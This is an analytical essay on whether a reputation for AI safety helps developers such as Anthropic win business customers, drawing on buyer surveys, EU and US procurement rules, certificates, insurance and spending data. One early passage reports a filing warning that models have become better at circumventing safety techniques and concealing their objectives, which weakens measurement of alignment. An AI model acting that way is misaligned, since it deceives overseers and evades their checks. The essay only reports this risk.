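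If Anthropic's managers do believe the warning, Anthropic would have more to lose from a lapse than its rivals, and in Klein and Leffler's theory the prospect of such a loss keeps a seller careful. But that wouldn't show that safety brought the customers in. A bank might choose Claude because it writes good code, then leave after a scandal because its directors could not defend a supplier that had broken its best-known promise. Anthropic would then carry the risk of a safety reputation without having earned much from it.

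According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It says its ability to measure their alignment, or how reliably they pursue the goals it intends, "may decline as a result". If Anthropic is losing its ability to measure alignment, a hospital that buys the model has little hope of measuring it. The hospital can judge only how Anthropic behaves, such as whether it admits to problems like this one.

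Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission in the S-1 while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his reading, it plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be an odd choice if Anthropic expected investors to see those sacrifices as a source of sales. Perhaps it expects them to value a reputation for safety but object to the sacrifices behind it.

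Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the rest of "pacing the frontier", a plan to limit how fast the most capable models advance, only if the whole industry does. This makes commercial sense if customers like a model that outsiders have inspected but would buy a competitor's better model rather than wait for it.

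Sales material and testimonials are weaker evidence because the seller usually chooses whom to quote. The nCino executive in Anthropic's sales sheet said that his company asked about security early on, but Anthropic would be unlikely to quote a bank that asked the same questions and then chose Gemini. Such testimony shows that some buyers ask about security. Finding out how often the answers decide a sale would require developers' records of the bids they lost and why, and companies rarely publish these.

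### What buyers told Menlo Ventures

The best survey result for the view that safety helps sell AI is two years old. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published a survey of 600 IT decision-makers in November 2024, according to Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024). Menlo reported that organisations moving to a new model most often cited "security and safety considerations", in a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2024).

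Menlo Ventures (2025) ran a smaller survey between June 30 and July 10, 2025. *Changing of the guard*, from the German technology site heise, lists three reasons respondents gave for switching supplier, and security had fallen to last among them.

| | Published November 2024 | June–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 600 IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees | 150 technical decision-makers at funded startups and at companies with 5,000 or more employees |
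| Security | 46% ("security and safety") | 22% ("security and compliance") |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Performance | 42% | 61% |
| Expanded capabilities | 41% | – |

The 2024 result is weaker evidence than the first-place ranking suggests. Even if all 600 people answered the question, security and safety's lead of two to five percentage points could be due to chance, so the four reasons were about equally common. The list also gave capability two entries and security and safety only one. Respondents could evidently name several reasons, since the figures add up to 173%. Between 42% and 83% of them named performance, expanded capabilities or both, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. If Menlo had listed capability as one reason and split security from safety, capability might well have ranked above them.

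"Security and safety" also combines data protection with other kinds of safety that buyers have less reason to pay for. The answer doesn't show which supplier gained, either. A company worried about security might have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, or from Anthropic to an open-weight model run on its own computers.

Menlo attributed Anthropic's gains that year mostly to the quality of its models. In the passage Willison quoted, Menlo says some enterprises left GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the state of the art. Tim Tully, a partner at Menlo, told CNBC that the shift came partly from Claude 3.5's progress and partly from most companies using three or more large models.

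The label changed from "safety" to "compliance", and the respondents changed from IT decision-makers to people who build AI applications, so the drop from 46% to 22% does not show that interest in safety collapsed. Builders judge a model largely by whether their application works. A bank's compliance department, which might block a purchase, would probably have ranked the reasons differently.

Very few people may have answered the 2025 question. Only 11% of respondents, about 16 people in a sample of 150, had switched suppliers in the past year. If Menlo asked only those people, 22% is three or four of them.

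The respondents who stayed with their supplier matter more to the case that a reputation for safety earns money. In the same survey, 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier and 23% had not changed models at all. Menlo Ventures calls switching "relatively easy, but increasingly rare". Trust might be one reason these customers stayed, but asking why people switch cannot show this. The figures would fit equally well if customers stayed because each supplier kept releasing good models.

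Menlo's later reports again explain spending by capability. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, attributed Anthropic's rise to its lead in coding, based on a survey of 495 American decision-makers from November 7 to 25, 2025. For the following year's report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers between September 8 and 26, 2026, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) says that "for now", "money follows capability". Deedy Das, another partner, said the strongest models were taking most of the money but that no company's lead was permanent.

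Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a good reason to doubt Menlo's estimates of Anthropic's market share, but it makes this explanation more believable. An investor gains if other people think a company's lead will last, and trust that took years to earn would suggest a more lasting lead than a model that rivals might beat next month. Yet Menlo has mostly attributed Anthropic's lead to its models. Menlo has some interest in saying this too, since the idea that customers choose the most capable models also favours expensive leading developers over cheap open-weight models.

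Tully and colleagues also estimate that 27% of spending on software with AI built in starts with individual users, against 7% for traditional software. An employee who signs up for a coding assistant probably hasn't read the developer's safety policy and may not have asked the security department. A reputation that helps a developer pass formal reviews doesn't help it in a sale that skips them, at least until the company decides to sign a larger contract.

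Startups have 91% of the market in AI software for finance and operations, according to Tully and colleagues, even though finance departments might seem the likeliest to reward caution. They attribute this to demands for accuracy that slow down established firms such as Intuit QuickBooks and leave room for newcomers. This resembles the burden on well-known companies in Jagadeesan and colleagues' theory. But the sums are still small, Menlo has invested in one of the startups, and the figures are about accounting software, not the developers of the models inside it. Incumbents kept their market position in IT and data science, where Menlo thinks reliability and deep integration matter more than speed.

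### What large companies told Andreessen Horowitz

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the third annual survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture firm that invests in OpenAI. The survey, published on January 30, covered 100 executives at vice-president level or above, all at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. More than half of the companies had over 10,000 employees.

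OpenAI's models were in regular use at 78% of these companies and Anthropic's at 44%, or just over 63% including companies that were testing them. In a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies from the data firm Yipit, OpenAI was at around 85% and Anthropic near 55%. If a reputation for safety were what large companies wanted most, Anthropic should not have been so far behind. But OpenAI had a head start, and Anthropic's share had risen by more since May 2025 than any other leading developer's.

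Executives who used Anthropic for software development and data analysis consistently cited rapid gains in capability as the reason. Consistent with this, three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then among its newest models, while many of OpenAI's customers kept older models that still worked well enough. OpenAI led in the uses that companies had adopted first, such as general chatbots and customer support. Most companies (81%) were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

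Executives said they trusted the developers more than before. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the companies that make them instead of through a cloud provider or another source, up from about 40% in March 2024. But Wang and colleagues describe this as growing trust in leading developers in general, and name both OpenAI and Anthropic. Trust that rises for every leading supplier may enlarge the market, but it doesn't give any of them an advantage over the others.

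"Trust" also had several meanings in these answers. Executives cited higher trust, through accuracy and explainability, as a benefit of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Trust of this kind is hard to separate from general quality.

The survey's most direct evidence that trust earns money concerns older software companies. When an established supplier offered an AI product, 65% of companies preferred to buy from that supplier, citing trust, easy integration and simpler purchasing. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft led in office chat assistants and, through GitHub Copilot, in coding tools. Microsoft earned that trust over decades of selling software to the same customers, so a chief information officer may prefer it without ever having compared companies' research on dangerous AI.

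Concern about security has led buyers to prefer open-weight models at some times and closed models at others. In an earlier a16z survey about plans for 2024, 46% of respondents preferred open-weight models, and control, including the security of their own data, mattered more to them than cost. They wanted to keep sensitive information away from the developers. By January 2026, companies were citing data security among their reasons for preferring closed models, which Wang and colleagues found surprising. A survey that records only that buyers care about security could therefore be evidence of demand for Anthropic's models or for a model that a company runs on its own servers.

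An outside company picked the January survey's participants from its own database, not at random, and Wang and colleagues warn that firms with more advanced uses of AI may be over-represented. The 34-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is too large to be due to sampling error, but the survey is much too small to give reliable results for regulated customers alone, with about 15 respondents in financial services and 10 in health care. Even with a random sample of 15 banks, a result of 50% could be off by about 25 points in either direction.

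Believers predict that regulated customers will be slower than others to leave when a rival releases a better model, but this is still untested. A useful survey would question a few hundred banks, hospitals and law firms alongside similar unregulated companies, then ask the same people again after the next big release. The surveys by Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz didn't do this.

### How buyers protect themselves

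Companies that distrust an AI model can add their own safeguards. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Built-in features from AI and cloud providers came second, ahead of both in-house controls and specialised AI-security products.

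This fits Tsoy's picture of businesses that add their own safety work to the developer's. It also limits the value of trust. A bank that controls which files any model can open has less to fear from a careless developer, so it has less reason to pay for a careful one. It still values developers' built-in features, but it can compare those directly without knowing the developer's reputation. Its own tools protect it much less against things it can't see, such as a developer secretly keeping its data.

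Buyers of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, face a similar choice over who runs the software that decides what each agent may access and what happens when it fails. In August 2026 the news site VentureBeat surveyed 169 people, most of whom make or influence decisions about buying AI, at organisations with 100 or more employees. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that their most common main concern about leaving this job to a model's developer was inflexibility across models and tools, at 28%. Being locked in to one supplier came fourth, at 16%.

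Even when asked who should control software that acts partly on its own, many buyers thought first about keeping their options open. This gives them a reason to avoid depending on any developer, including the one they trust most.

The same survey gives some support to the idea that buyers consider Anthropic more often than its current sales suggest. Of 121 organisations that named agent platforms they might adopt, add or replace within a year, 36 named Anthropic's and 41 named OpenAI's. In the survey, 45 organisations already used Anthropic's and 75 used OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore attracted more interest relative to its number of current users, though slightly less in total. Its reputation for safety could explain that interest, but so could its coding models.

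These results can also change quickly. The most popular main platform in VentureBeat's surveys was Microsoft's in the spring, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August, so each of the three companies could have advertised first place by choosing which month to cite. Marshall attributes the changes to shifts in who answered. Respondents volunteer, and in August they came disproportionately from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

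### What buyers would give up for safety

Executives can easily say they value safety when a survey doesn't ask what they would give up for it. EY (2026), a professional services firm, came closer to asking about that tradeoff. The sixth round of its survey of American executives found that senior leaders would accept higher overhead and slower rollouts in return for protecting their data and governing autonomous systems.

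Executives would also pay more to "cut single-vendor risk". This is spending on caution, but the money goes towards a second supplier or the software that connects the suppliers. EY sells advice to companies facing these problems, so it benefits if the problems seem urgent.

A manager who promised in a survey to put trust before cost may find it harder to do so when the finance department asks what the company got for its money. Axios cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% of companies said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were beginning to realize how much they were spending on Claude.

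Buyers' stated views of Chinese open-weight models can be roughly compared with what they later did. In mid-2025, Menlo cited companies' reluctance to buy from Chinese developers as one reason open models were not gaining ground. That November, Tully and colleagues still found enterprises particularly cautious about Chinese open models, which made up roughly 10% of enterprises' use of open models. By September 2026, Chinese models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open models, according to 岳. Open models overall cost about 13 cents per million tokens on average, compared with 70 cents for closed ones.

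This suggests that buyers became less wary once the models were good and cheap enough. But the 10% is a share of use and the 89% a share of spending, and open models still received only 4% of companies' total spending on models. Some buyers may also have addressed their worry instead of dropping it, since a company that runs a Chinese model on American computers doesn't have to send any data to China.

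The standard way to measure what people would give up for a feature is a choice experiment. Respondents choose repeatedly between invented offers that differ in price and a few other features, and researchers infer from their choices what each feature is worth to them. No published experiment appears to have had business buyers trade an AI developer's safety record or certification against price, so the price premium for a safety reputation remains unmeasured, even in surveys.

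Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Suppose 300 purchasing managers at banks each see a dozen pairs of offers. The two models do equally well on the bank's own tests, but only one has passed an independent safety inspection, and it costs *D* dollars more per million tokens. A common statistical model, the logit, gives the probability that a manager chooses the inspected one as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − k × D))

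Here *s* is how strongly the managers prefer the inspected model, and *k* is how sensitive they are to price. They split evenly when *D* equals *s* ÷ *k*, so the inspection is worth *s* ÷ *k* dollars per million tokens to them. If 73% choose the inspected model when the prices are equal, *s* is about 1. If 62% still choose it when it costs $1 more, *k* is about 0.5, and the inspection is worth about $2.

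Adding developers' names to the offers for half of the managers would separate the effect of reputation from that of safety itself. If managers would pay $2 more for any inspected model but nothing more if it came from Anthropic, they would be paying for the inspection rather than Anthropic's reputation.

Real banks would probably pay less than the experiment suggested, because managers in a survey aren't spending real money and part of their job is to look responsible. Researchers who study shoppers can reduce this problem by making people buy one of the things they chose, but no bank will agree to sign a contract based on its survey answers.

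The experiment would be more reliable at showing whether safety is a threshold requirement. If it is, managers would reject an uninspected model even at a steep discount, but would pay almost nothing for a second inspection of a model that had already passed one.

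## What procurement rules ask of an AI supplier

When a bank buys an AI model, its supervisor expects it to judge the risk, question the supplier, write certain terms into the contract and plan how to end the arrangement, even if its directors already trust the developer. A reputation for safety can affect the purchase only where these rules leave the bank some choice. Following one purchase from beginning to end shows where they do.

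Suppose a mid-sized bank in the European Union wants a model that reads loan applications and drafts summaries for its credit officers. The main law on such purchases is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). It covers the information and communications technology (ICT) services that financial companies buy from outside suppliers, whether a small software firm or Amazon. Banks have had to comply since January 17, 2025, according to Legiscope's *DORA Third-Party ICT Risk Management Obligations*. American banks rely mostly on guidance, which examiners use in inspections but which doesn't have the force of law.

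### Classifying the job

Before approaching any developer, the bank decides whether the model would support a "critical or important" function under DORA, such as one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances or interrupt its services. Reading loan applications might count, but tidying up meeting minutes would not. The EU's AI Act separately treats systems that assess consumers' creditworthiness as high-risk.

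American supervisors also look mainly at how a bank uses AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, gave its examiners a framework for this on November 4, 2026. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by what could happen if the system fails, how much the bank lets it decide, and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

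Under this approach, Claude and Grok would get the same classification if they did the same job with the same permissions. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists a model's origin among the factors a bank may weigh. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology. This favours every Western developer, because Chinese open-weight models are among the cheapest alternatives to Claude and GPT, but it gives Anthropic no advantage over OpenAI.

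The classification also limits how much a supplier's reputation can matter later, because a low-risk use gets a lighter review. If a bank spends most of its AI budget on routine jobs, its compliance department may closely examine only a small part of that budget.

### Questioning the supplier

The bank then sends the candidates a questionnaire, which usually covers where the developer stores data, who can read it, which subcontractors are involved and how quickly the developer reports incidents. Under DORA, banks may sign only with suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards. For a critical function, the bank must also consider whether the supplier uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards. A supplier could therefore benefit from exceeding the minimum on information security, but not from doing more to prevent misuse or catastrophe.

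Those who believe a reputation for safety earns money partly argue that a bank answers for its supplier's mistakes. Under Article 28 of DORA, which appears in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, a bank that uses outside technology must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations. That gives the bank a reason to choose a careful developer. But the bank can't use the developer's reputation as a defence if something goes wrong, so it has to make its own checks and keep evidence of them.

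Tyche Consulting distinguishes between models a US bank builds and models it rents. The rented ones are still governed by guidance on outside suppliers that federal regulators issued in June 2023. In it, the regulators suggest that banks look at a supplier's experience, history of complaints and lawsuits, finances, security and insurance. A developer's record can therefore count in a bank's review, but the guidance doesn't specify how much weight it should get.

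Banks have had less help in judging the models themselves. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says examiners won't criticise banks for not following it. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* notes that the guidance leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management, which controls are appropriate for anything it omits.

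This vagueness could help a trusted supplier. A risk manager who doesn't know what an examiner will ask may choose the developer that is easiest to defend. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a document on third-party risk management from banking trade groups, says examiners apply the 2023 guidance inconsistently, so managers have reason to worry. But the easiest choice to defend may be a company the bank has used for years, such as Microsoft or Amazon. Andreessen Horowitz's survey found a preference for established suppliers among large companies in general.

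Examiners' questions are also becoming easier to predict. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published the questions, documents and risk levels that examiners may use. A good reputation is most useful when nobody knows how much evidence is enough, so it loses part of its advantage now that any developer can prepare answers to the published questions.

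A bank may not question the developer if it buys the model inside another company's product. When a bank buys lending software that runs on Claude, its supplier is the software company, and Anthropic is the supplier's supplier. Bankers call such companies "Nth parties". In its document, the Consumer Bankers Association asks regulators to clarify how far a bank must supervise them directly. Until regulators do, Anthropic's reputation probably matters more to the software company that picks the model than to the bank.

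### The AI Act and its code of practice

The European bank will probably also ask whether the developer complies with the AI Act. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them and adopt a copyright policy. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

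Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. It lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and Kroet (2025) reports that the company said the code restricts innovation. Kroet adds that the law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

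A bank can use the list to check a candidate supplier quickly. It includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not Meta or the large Chinese developers. It matches developers' reputations poorly. xAI, whose Grok is one of the less restricted models, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the law's requirements on transparency and copyright.

The safety chapter covers the kind of precaution Anthropic is best known for. Anthropic adopted its responsible scaling policy voluntarily, but in Europe, Article 55 now requires every developer of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. In Shapiro's theory, an enforced minimum reduces a careful seller's premium. If regulators enforce Article 55 well, Anthropic may have helped to create a safer market in which its caution earns a smaller premium.

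### What certificates cover

Most banks can't send a team to inspect every supplier, so they ask for evidence from outside assessors. Four kinds of this evidence are most common in sales of AI to businesses and governments.

| Evidence | What an assessor examines | What passing does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accountant reports on a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over privacy, confidentiality and reliable service | That the model's answers are correct |
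| ISO/IEC 27001 | An auditor checks how a company manages information security | That the model resists misuse |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An auditor checks how a company manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses effects on people | That any particular model is safe |
| FedRAMP | Assessors compare a cloud service's security with the US government's requirements | That the developer tests for catastrophic dangers |

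SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate. A Type 1 report describes a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. The longer test helps customers judge what they cannot see for themselves, such as whether unauthorized staff could open their files.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to what people usually mean by AI safety, but it covers a company's procedures rather than its models. Two developers could both pass even if one released much more dangerous models, as long as each followed a proper process for identifying and handling risks. A buyer who wants to know how often a model invents facts will learn more from testing the model than from the certificate.

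The large suppliers already meet the common requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's cloud division were all offering SOC 2 reports by 2025. Amazon's cloud division announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, describing itself as one of the first frontier AI developers to have one. Being early may have helped Anthropic with a few buyers, but that advantage ends once rivals pass the same audit.

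FedRAMP works much the same way. JD Supra, an online library of legal commentary, calls authorisation "an initial gating item to market entry" for AI suppliers that operate in the cloud. During 2025, agencies could get Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models through cloud services authorised at FedRAMP's High level, which covers the most sensitive unclassified data. Authorisation kept out suppliers without the money or patience to get it, but it gave agencies no reason to prefer one of these three developers over the others.

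When a certificate is a threshold requirement, a developer without it can lose the sale, so each developer has a financial reason to get it. But once a bank's shortlist contains only developers that have the certificate, none of them can charge extra for it.

### What goes into the contract

DORA requires certain contract terms, however much the bank trusts the developer. For critical functions, Hannes Snellman says these include the developer's duty to cooperate fully with on-site inspections by the bank, its supervisors or someone they appoint. An inspector could check, for example, whether the developer deleted loan applications as promised. The bank can therefore rely less on the developer's reputation, though a mid-sized bank may never use this right against a large American developer.

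The bank must also be able to end the contract if it finds evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages technology risks. This makes it easier for customers to act on a lapse, so in theory a smaller premium is enough to keep the developer careful. Regulation could therefore make reputation a better safeguard without making it more profitable.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA similarly requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with an AI supplier before the supplier handles identifiable patient records. The supplier agrees to limit how it uses the records, protect them, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the records if it can.

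A developer has to sign these privacy and security agreements to get the work, however good its reputation, and it can compete even if it has done little safety research. The agreements don't reward work on preventing engineered epidemics or on stopping models from deceiving their operators. A developer's precautions against misuse can even make it harder to win the work, if they require it to keep and review text that a hospital wants deleted.

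The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's buying, published a revised draft of its contract terms for language models in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft applies to models that process government data and bars suppliers from training on that data. The draft also requires models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty where necessary and avoid favouring "ideological dogmas". It drops an earlier requirement for a licence covering "any lawful Government purpose", the kind of term at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

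Under the draft, suppliers also need not reveal source code, trade secrets or a model's trained parameters, so an agency would still have to take some safety claims on trust. But the draft defines good conduct mostly in terms of data protection and political neutrality, so Anthropic's work on catastrophic risk would earn it little credit.

### Who pays when insurance does not

The bank may also want to know who would pay for a serious mistake. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. The 2021 number was very small, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. The report also found that standard insurance policies leave large gaps, which matters more to a buyer. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American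 insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

A bank whose insurance policy excludes losses caused by AI must bear them itself or persuade the developer to share them. If the bank bears them, it has more reason to choose a reliable model. Getting the developer to share them may not make the bank better off, because in Tsoy's analysis a developer that takes on more of the accident costs charges a higher fee to cover them.

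Insurers could put a price on a developer's safety record by charging its customers less if it is careful. Suppose the bank pays €1 million a year for its model, and insurance costs €60,000 a year less with Claude than with an equally good rival. The bank could then pay up to 6% more for Claude without being worse off. To do this, insurers would need to know how losses differ between developers. They may find that losses depend more on what customers let the model do than on who developed it, as the OCC's approach to classification implies.

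The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, insures AI agents that are certified to meet its standard, AIUC-1. The certificate is for the finished agent, so a software company could earn it with an agent built on either Claude or GPT. This arrangement rewards companies that use a model carefully at least as much as it rewards the model's developer.

### Scoring the bids

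If several acceptable candidates remain, the bank has to choose between them. Public bodies usually have to explain in advance how they will choose, so their rules are more informative than a private bank's. The US government's instructions to federal agencies are in the Office of Management and Budget's memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It doesn't cover national security systems or common commercial products that happen to contain AI.

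The memo requires agencies to test the models on offer as far as practicable before choosing one. Reputation therefore matters less wherever a test can measure what the agency cares about. An agency that has tried two models on its own documents doesn't need to judge their accuracy by how carefully each developer talks about risk. The memo also advises agencies to check proposals for new risks before they choose a supplier, so a known safety problem could still lead an agency to reject a bid.

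Agencies may also use several other criteria, for which the memo suggests no weights. These include software connections that work with other companies' products, open-source licences, clear pricing, and thorough documentation of how a supplier developed and tested its model. Anthropic might do well on documentation because it publishes a lot about its models, but the memo includes documentation because it helps agencies switch suppliers.

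The weights determine what a good score on safety is worth. Suppose a tender offers 40 points for price, 50 for performance and 10 for safety. The cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and a bid that costs twice as much gets 20. Two developers tie on performance, but one scores 9 for safety and the other 7. If *W* is the number of points for price and *s* is the lead on safety, the safer developer can charge more than its rival by up to

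s ÷ (W − s)

In this example, the possible premium is 2 ÷ 38, or about 5%. If the tender moved 10 points from performance to safety and the developers earned the same marks as before, the lead would double to 4 points and the possible premium would rise to about 11%. If safety were pass or fail and both developers passed, the premium would be zero.

A small advantage in performance can cancel such a lead. In the original tender, the rival would catch up by scoring 2 more of the 50 performance points. A safety score helps most when bids are close, and new models often change which developer is ahead. To find out how often safety decides a contract, researchers would need the losing bids, as well as scoring sheets that list safety separately from data security and reliability.

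A private bank may not formally score suppliers. Its credit department might want the most accurate model, while its compliance department wants the one that would cause the fewest problems in an inspection. Compliance can often block a purchase but can rarely make the credit department use a model it dislikes. At such a bank, a supplier could therefore lose a sale over a bad safety record more easily than it could win one with a good record.

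### Watching the model after the sale

The bank continues its checks after it signs the contract. Federal agencies must be able to monitor a model regularly, for instance every three or six months, using test data that the supplier cannot see. The memo also encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards, and that the supplier restore the old version if a new one does not. This is easier if the developer gives notice of changes and keeps old versions available. Customers might well pay for that kind of reliability, but they can specify it in the contract.

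Monitoring can catch common mistakes more easily than rare ones. The OCC's framework, as summarised by Morrison Foerster, suggests that banks monitor average performance and also watch for unusual events that could cause serious harm. But a bank that checks 1,000 summaries a month has only about a 10% chance each month of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. The bank still depends on the developer's own testing to find such faults, so a developer's good record remains useful evidence.

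Supervision also makes it harder to switch suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may revisit its privacy review whenever the model, provider, data or purpose changes. If the review takes months, the bank may stay with its supplier even after a rival releases a slightly better model. Regulated customers could therefore look more loyal than others even if they don't trust their suppliers more.

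Staying with the same developer saves a customer only part of the work of switching, because a new model from that developer can also prompt a review. A bank that uses Claude may have to repeat its tests each time it moves to a new version, though it can keep its contract with Anthropic and much of the security paperwork.

### Planning to leave

Before it signs, the bank must consider how dependent the contract would make it on the supplier. For critical functions, DORA's Article 29, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022), requires it to consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable" and whether the bank already has several important contracts with the same company. The bank must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers.

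These questions turn some commercial strengths into drawbacks. Being hard to replace may help a developer keep its customers, but a bank has to treat it as a risk. Google's many products give it more to lose from a scandal, which in theory makes it more trustworthy. But a bank that already runs its systems on Google's cloud would depend on Google even more if it added Gemini. Buying Claude through Amazon raises the same problem for a bank that relies on Amazon's cloud. Buying it directly from Anthropic would avoid adding to that dependence but would require another supplier review.

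DORA also requires a documented and tested exit plan for critical functions. According to Hannes Snellman's summary, the contract terms include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. Naming an alternative in the plan takes little work, but a serious test means running loan applications through a second model, rewriting the instructions and checking the results, so the bank does much of the work of switching in advance.

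Suppose the bank expects to spend €3 million on its model over three years, and switching suppliers would cost €500,000. Its supplier could charge nearly 17% more than an equally good rival before the bank would save money by leaving. If the bank has already spent €400,000 of the switching cost on testing its exit plan, the supplier could charge only about 3% more. A bank that trusted its supplier might still agree to pay a higher price, but the supplier could no longer rely on switching costs to keep the bank from leaving.

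American federal contracts must also include protections against lock-in, such as the right to move data and models elsewhere. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* describes a requirement for open data formats in GSA's original draft clause. The Office of Management and Budget also lets agencies reward bids that don't require a minimum spend. The minimums that Anthropic has been seeking from large customers could therefore count against it in a federal tender.

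Bank supervisors also worry about concentration. The OCC (2025) warned in a request for comments that consolidation among banks' essential suppliers, including AI suppliers, can reduce the competitive pressure to serve small banks well. Anand and colleagues report that the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and other supervisors in Europe want banks to have better recovery plans, because AI could cause serious disruption sooner than the supervisors had feared. To meet that demand, a bank needs a way to keep working when a model fails, even if a careful developer made it.

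DORA requires a bank to consider alternatives but doesn't force it to pay two developers. The bank may decide that relying on one supplier is worth the risk, especially for minor uses. Its fallback could be a team of employees or an open-weight model on its own computers. But a second commercial supplier is often the simplest way to show a supervisor that the exit plan would work.

Developers wouldn't necessarily earn less if customers bought from two suppliers instead of one. Suppose three equally good developers compete for banks that each choose one supplier. Each developer wins a third of the banks and gets all their spending. If every bank instead chooses two suppliers and splits its spending evenly, each developer wins two-thirds of the banks but gets half as much from each, so its revenue stays the same if prices do.

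The most trusted developer has more to lose when banks split their work between two suppliers. If it would have won 60% of the banks as sole supplier, an even split would limit it to half the market, even if every bank chose it as one of the two. The other half would go to developers that had met the minimum requirements. Banks could give the trusted developer more than half of their work, but each would still have a tested alternative to mention in price negotiations.

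Anthropic might still gain from these rules, because OpenAI was more often the existing supplier in Andreessen Horowitz's survey of large companies. If regulated companies are similar, many that need a second supplier will already use OpenAI, and Anthropic's reputation could help it get chosen. Each company decides separately how much work to send to each supplier, and can change that at any time.

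## What spending records show about market share and loyalty

Payment records show which AI developers a company paid, and sometimes how much, but not why. Their advantage over surveys is that they don't rely on buyers to explain their motives. If a reputation for safety earns money, the effect should still appear in these records. For example, Anthropic should lose fewer customers than OpenAI, and should keep more of its customers' spending when OpenAI releases a better model.

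### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Ramp, which supplies American businesses with corporate cards and expense software, publishes a monthly index of what they buy from AI companies. It counts a business as Anthropic's customer if the business paid Anthropic anything that month by card or invoice. The result is an adoption rate, so a start-up with one $20 subscription counts as much as a company that spends $20 million.

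Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that OpenAI was far ahead of Anthropic in January 2026, and Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by April. The July figures below come from Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026), and the October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

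| Share of Ramp's businesses that paid | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.5% | 34.4% | almost 44% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 35.9% | 32.3% | about 40% | 40.6% |
| Any AI supplier | 46.8% | 50.6% | nearly 56% | 56.8% |

Most of Anthropic's gain came in the spring, when its public dispute with the Pentagon may also have attracted customers. Since July its rate has risen by only about a point.

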